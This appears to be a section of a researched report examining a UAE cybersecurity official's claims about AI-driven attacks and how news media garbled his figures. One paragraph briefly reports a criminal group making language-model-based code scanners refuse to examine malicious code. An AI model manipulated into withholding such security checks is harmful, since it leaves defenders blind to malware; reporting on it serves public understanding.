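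In Washington in September 2025, Al Kuwaiti predicted that in five years AI would help defenders more than criminals and early warning systems would "detect [cyber] attacks before they happen", Combs reported in *AI will help cybersecurity experts more than criminals, senior UAE official says*. In November 2026 he said the Council relies on AI to spot threats early, neutralise them, respond and deter attackers, Al Bayan reported.

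At the Dubai audit conference, he said that AI can distinguish normal from abnormal patterns in transfers, invoices and other transactions. Network defence works in much the same way. Older security software compares files and traffic with a list of known threats, so it can miss anything that isn't on the list. A system that looks for abnormal behaviour first learns what is usual. It might learn that an accountant's computer is active from eight to five and sends small files to three servers. If the computer sends a huge file to an unknown server at three in the morning, the system flags the event. It then ranks the event against other alerts, perhaps higher because the computer holds payroll data, and an analyst looks at the top of the list.

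The main weakness is false alarms. Suppose a network produces a million events a day, of which ten are hostile, and a detector catches nine of the ten while wrongly flagging only one harmless event in a thousand. Analysts would receive about 1,009 alerts, of which 1,000 would be false. (These numbers are invented, but real attacks are also rare compared with ordinary activity.) Making the detector less sensitive would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks.

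A system that learns a network's normal behaviour may be unable to tell an employee from a spy who logs in with that employee's stolen password during office hours. If an intruder is already in the network while the system is learning, the system may treat the intrusion as normal. Ordinary behaviour also changes in a crisis, so a bank that moves its services to another data centre can set off alarms when there is no attack.

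Attackers can also target the defenders' AI. Ynetnews reported that a criminal group found a way to make scanners based on language models refuse to examine malicious code. The Russian group rebuilds its malware automatically, which directly threatens defences that recognise known files, and Anthropic concluded that such automation shifts the burden back onto defenders. Google, meanwhile, uses AI agents to find and repair software flaws before attackers can exploit them. It is too early to judge Al Kuwaiti's five-year forecast, and he did not say how he would measure which side AI had helped more.

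"Before they happen" could mean that defenders see preparations, such as someone scanning a network or registering a web address that resembles a bank's. It could also mean that they catch an intruder before any damage, or hear from another organisation that has already met the same attacker. Al Kuwaiti's example in Washington was an attack on a previously unknown software flaw, which defenders stopped before it did harm. Combs reported that a technology partner gave the first alert. That is a good argument for partnerships, but it is little evidence about AI unless the partner's detection depended on it.

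The Council's threat bulletins also spread warnings in this way. In April 2026, Khaleej Times and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East both reported that the Council sends more than 200 a day to government bodies and companies. If one company reports a malicious address, others can block it before the attacker reaches them. But 200 a day is about one every seven minutes, which is more than a small security team could study. The bulletins are therefore useful mainly if software can process them or each organisation receives only the relevant ones. The daily total doesn't measure how many attacks the warnings prevent.

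"In cybersecurity and in artificial intelligence, technology alone is not enough," Al Kuwaiti told a United Nations conference on 30 June 2026, according to Ciric (2026) in *'Technology alone is not enough'*. He said in November that people come first and technology second.

### The claims of complete security

He has twice spoken of total security. In Washington he said that "100 per cent security" was possible if people design their systems well and choose suitable AI. That condition makes the claim almost impossible to refute, because anyone can attribute a breach to bad design. On the Sharjah podcast he made an unconditional claim about the present: "Our cyber space is 100 per cent secure."

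Taken literally, that claim is false by his own account. On the same podcast he said that private institutions had suffered "complex, AI-driven wiper attacks that managed to reach even their backup servers". Backups are the main way to recover from a wiper attack, so an attacker who reaches them may be able to make the data loss permanent. His remark about financial services recovering within 24 hours and the data breaches among the incidents he listed in February also suggest that the claim is not literally true.

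The Council's 2025 report with CPX is also hard to reconcile with complete security. Besides counting the 223,800 potentially exposed assets, the report found that half of the critical vulnerabilities had gone unaddressed for over five years, according to Gulf News. Attackers have not necessarily entered the exposed systems, and the owners may have fixed many of the flaws since. Still, a flaw left open for five years gives attackers a way in without advanced AI, and AI makes such flaws easier to find.

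More charitably, he may have meant essential services, not every network in the country. In August 2026 he said that the defences intercept attacks before they disrupt services or affect residents and businesses, Ata reported. In November he said they had stopped attempts to use wipers against electricity, water, desalination, education and healthcare. An attacker could destroy a private company's files without interrupting any of these services.

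In remarks that Al Bayan published on 14 November, Al Kuwaiti said that the national cloud, a group of data centres under the country's own control, had made up for the disruption of some services during the recent crisis and kept banking, health and government work going. He did not say what had caused the disruption, which may have been the drone strikes on Amazon's data centres rather than a cyberattack. If "secure" means that essential services continue when some systems fail, the claim is reasonable, but that kind of resilience is little help to a private company when wiper malware has reached its backups.

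## How news media reported the claims

Most people who know Al Kuwaiti's figures read them in articles two or three retellings removed from what he said. News outlets usually kept his numbers but sometimes changed what those numbers measured. Few mentioned how much he had left unexplained.

### From statement to report

Al Kuwaiti usually gives a figure to WAM, to an Arabic daily or to a conference audience. English-language newspapers in the UAE repeat it, and websites abroad then summarise their reports. In April 2026, for example, he spoke about ChatGPT to Emarat Al Youm, an Arabic daily. Ata relayed his remarks in English for Gulf News, crediting the daily. The trade site SC Media then ran a three-paragraph brief, *Iran-linked actors using ChatGPT for cyber ops*, which credits only Gulf News.

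SC Media's brief is mostly faithful to Ata's story, but it changed one point in shortening it. Ata reported that the UAE's defences contain most threats, and separately listed measures the country had taken, including crisis drills. SC Media merged the two, presenting the drills as one of the ways the defences detect and contain attacks.

SC Media also published a second brief, *UAE faces surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*, which credits another trade site, The Cyber Express. It gives the same range of 500,000 to 700,000 attacks a day and the same reference to ChatGPT, but describes an "unprecedented surge" rather than Ata's "sharp rise". Both briefs seem to go back to the same remarks, so the second may not independently confirm the first.

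After WAM published the Council's statement of 21 February 2026 about "terrorist" attacks, Reuters and Bloomberg summarised it for newspapers and broadcasters around the world. The Philippine broadcaster DZRH ran the Reuters text under the headline *UAE foils cyber attacks, state news agency says* (2026), which attributes the claim to WAM.

Arabic outlets can spread a figure just as quickly. On 16 September, Khalil reported in Emarat Al Youm that the UAE had stopped 640,000 attacks in one day, and Sky News Arabia used the same number in its headline, *UAE Foils 640,000 Cyberattacks in One Day* (2026).

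### What changed in the retelling

News outlets misreported the figure of 71.4 per cent, from the WAM interview of 18 February 2026, more often than any other. In the text Aletihad printed, it is the share of tracked groups that were state-sponsored (15 out of 21). But Aletihad's headline applied it to "cyber threats", which could mean either groups or attacks. Khaleej Times used the same phrase in *Over 70% of cyber threats targeting UAE are state-sponsored, authority says* (2026).

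In *Most digital and disinformation threats against UAE are state sponsored*, Combs reported in The National that 71.4 per cent of attacks were state-sponsored. The next day, Gulf Today's *UAE has ecosystem capable of facing digital threats* (2026) applied the percentage to the 90,000 to 200,000 daily breach attempts. That would mean 64,000 to 143,000 state-sponsored attempts a day, but Al Kuwaiti never gave such a figure. The Pakistani broadcaster ARY News was more cautious in *UAE thwarts cyber attacks, state news agency says*, writing only that "many" of the attempts were state-sponsored.

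Some of this confusion came from WAM's text. It calls all 21 groups APT groups, a term that many readers associate with states, and only later classes six of them as criminals or hacktivists. It also says that 66.7 per cent of "state-sponsored actor origins" were in Asia and 14.3 per cent in Europe. Those percentages match 14 and three of the 21 groups, but 14.3 per cent of the 15 groups not classed as criminals or hacktivists isn't a whole number. The breakdown therefore probably covers all 21 groups. Combs repeated it with WAM's "state-sponsored" label.

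Combs also changed two details in the same passage. WAM had named Asia, Europe and South America as the main origins of attacks, but Combs wrote South Africa instead of South America, which casts suspicion on a single country that WAM had not mentioned. Combs also described WAM's 60 "hacktivist and cybercriminal actors" as 60 hacktivist groups, omitting the cybercriminals.

The largest arithmetic error came in August 2026, when Ata reported in Gulf News that the UAE was blocking 600,000 attacks a day, or "416 every second". The correct rate is about 416 a minute, or seven a second. The same sentence gave the correct hourly figure, 25,000, but Gulf News repeated 416 a second in the headline. Ata credited Al Bayan for Al Kuwaiti's remarks, and the error may have started there.

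Other articles dropped or changed the date of a figure. In *Who signs off when AI acts for you?*, published in Gulf News, Pereira (2026) wrote that daily attempts had passed 800,000 and, in the next sentence, that the Council had logged 128 confirmed incidents. Pereira did not mention that all 128 date from the first seven weeks of the year, before the war. A reader in October would naturally take 128 for a current total and conclude that attacks had soared while very few did any harm. If incidents had continued at their early pace, there would have been about 760 by then.

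In Pereira's article, the Council's figures helped make the case for buying protection. Pereira wrote that the numbers "explain the urgency", then quoted executives from four technology companies on the risks of AI agents and described one company's security product.

Dubai Eye mistakenly reported the 71 million attacks of 2023 as the total for one quarter of 2024. That would be about 780,000 attacks a day, close to the highest figures Al Kuwaiti gave during the war two years later. The station credited WAM, so the mistake could be the agency's or Al Kuwaiti's.

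The most serious change was to attribute all of the attacks that Al Kuwaiti reported in April to Iran-linked hackers. It appears in GCC AI Research's *Up to 700,000 daily cyberattacks from Iran-linked hackers, UAE warns*, an aggregator's entry for a Jerusalem Post article. Ata's account of his remarks gives no figure for Iran's share. When Dubai Eye reported his September radio interview, it noted that he did not give one then either.

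### Attribution and headlines

Some outlets made clear how much the Council's February statement left out. The most sceptical was The Record, a news site owned by Recorded Future. Greig noted in *UAE claims it stopped ‘terrorist’ ransomware attack* that the Council had not responded to requests for comment. But Greig also gave readers reason to take the claim seriously by citing a 2024 statement from American agencies that Iran's government had worked with ransomware gangs to attack several countries, including the UAE. The article correctly reported the figure of more than 70 per cent as a share of threat actors.

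Greig's opening sentence describes one ransomware attack "this weekend". The Council had announced several attacks, some of them phishing campaigns, and the weekend was only when it published the statement. Bloomberg's more exact article, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star printed as *UAE says it foiled a wave of cyberattacks on vital sectors* (2026), said the authorities had not said how many attacks occurred or exactly when. It also gave the correct period for the 128 incidents.

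Newspapers in the UAE sometimes point out missing details too. On 22 February, The National noted that WAM had named the regions state-sponsored attackers came from "without specifying countries". It added that Western governments usually accuse Russia, China, North Korea and Iran of such attacks, and that all four deny it.

In July 2026, Hancock wrote in Fortune that daily attack attempts had risen from roughly 200,000 to as many as 700,000, without naming a source. The two numbers appear to come from separate statements by Al Kuwaiti. Leaving out his name makes an official's estimate read like an established measurement.

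Headlines about ChatGPT were often worded more strongly than the articles beneath them. On 1 April, Khaleej Times used the headline "Iran ‘weaponises ChatGPT’ as cyberattacks on UAE triple to 600,000". The inner quotation marks suggest that Al Kuwaiti used those words, but the article does not quote him using them. It attributes the use of ChatGPT to "state-linked hackers" and mentions Iran only in the phrase "the Iran war". His remarks on the Sharjah podcast, which the article covers, gave the headline some basis, but the article does not contain the accusation against Iran.

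MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East added "Says Official" to its headline about Iran and ChatGPT, but began the article by saying that the official had "revealed" the hackers' use of AI. Khaleej Times wrote that he "confirmed" the 600,000 figure. Both verbs imply that a claim is true, while "said" does not.

### What reporters asked and added

Khaleej Times spoke to Al Kuwaiti directly, but its article does not explain what he counts as an attack, and neither do the articles by Ata, Hancock and Pereira. Khaleej Times, Ata and SC Media reported the ChatGPT claim in April without a response from OpenAI or Iran. The reporters may have asked and received no answer, but they could have said so, as Greig did about the Council.

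Reporters also have good reasons to repeat what Al Kuwaiti says. He is the responsible official, his warnings are news, and no outside body can count the attacks for the whole country. In wartime, a newspaper can't hold back a warning for months until a security company publishes its own data. Some of the coverage is useful whatever the true number of attacks is. Ata's April article, for example, included his advice to turn on multi-factor authentication and avoid unknown links.

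Some journalists also cited evidence other than official statements. In 2023 Al Shouk cited the security company Proofpoint, which found that 64 per cent of businesses in the country had suffered a ransomware attack in 2022. Hancock cited a Help AG report that found AI had allowed attackers to complete attacks 65 per cent faster in the first quarter of 2026. Both companies sell security services, and neither figure can be used to check Al Kuwaiti's count.

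### The 40 "terrorist" groups

On 19 November 2026, several outlets reported that Al Kuwaiti had linked attacks to more than 40 groups and more than 20 countries. Pakistani outlet Geo News' *UAE links cyber attacks to more than 40 terrorist groups* (2026) called the groups terrorist, as did Ali in Gulf News, but Al Bayan did not. Ali and Al Bayan give different titles for the session at which he spoke, so he may have used the word on one occasion and not on the other.

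Gulf News presented the groups as a discovery, with the headline "UAE uncovers 40 terrorist groups". But if they are the same proxy groups and sympathisers that Al Kuwaiti mentioned in April, he had given the number more than seven months earlier, and only the term "terrorist groups" was new.

The role of the 20 countries is also unclear. Ali described a network spanning them, which suggests that the groups operate there. Al Bayan's Arabic sentence could also mean that the threats extended to more than 20 countries, in which case some may be victims.

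Geo News reported that Al Kuwaiti had spoken "on Thursday", 19 November, at the World Police Summit in Dubai. But Emarat Al Youm's *220 Specialists from 90 Countries Take Part in the "Police Summit" in Dubai* (2026), published before the summit, gave its dates as 16 to 18 November. Unless the schedule changed, Geo News had either the day or the event wrong. Ali's Gulf News article doesn't resolve the discrepancy because it names the session but not the event.

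Geo News was more careful about Iran, writing that Al Kuwaiti "alleged" that Iran and networks linked to its Revolutionary Guards were among those behind the threats. Ali also attributed the remarks to him, but mentioned Iran's responsibility in passing, as if it were established. Neither article lists the 40 groups or explains what makes them terrorists. In Al Bayan's report, Al Kuwaiti said the authorities had found more than 200 accounts on X, Instagram and other platforms spreading rumours about the country, and had acted against them. That figure would be easier to check, because outsiders could look up the accounts if he published their names, but Al Bayan did not list any.
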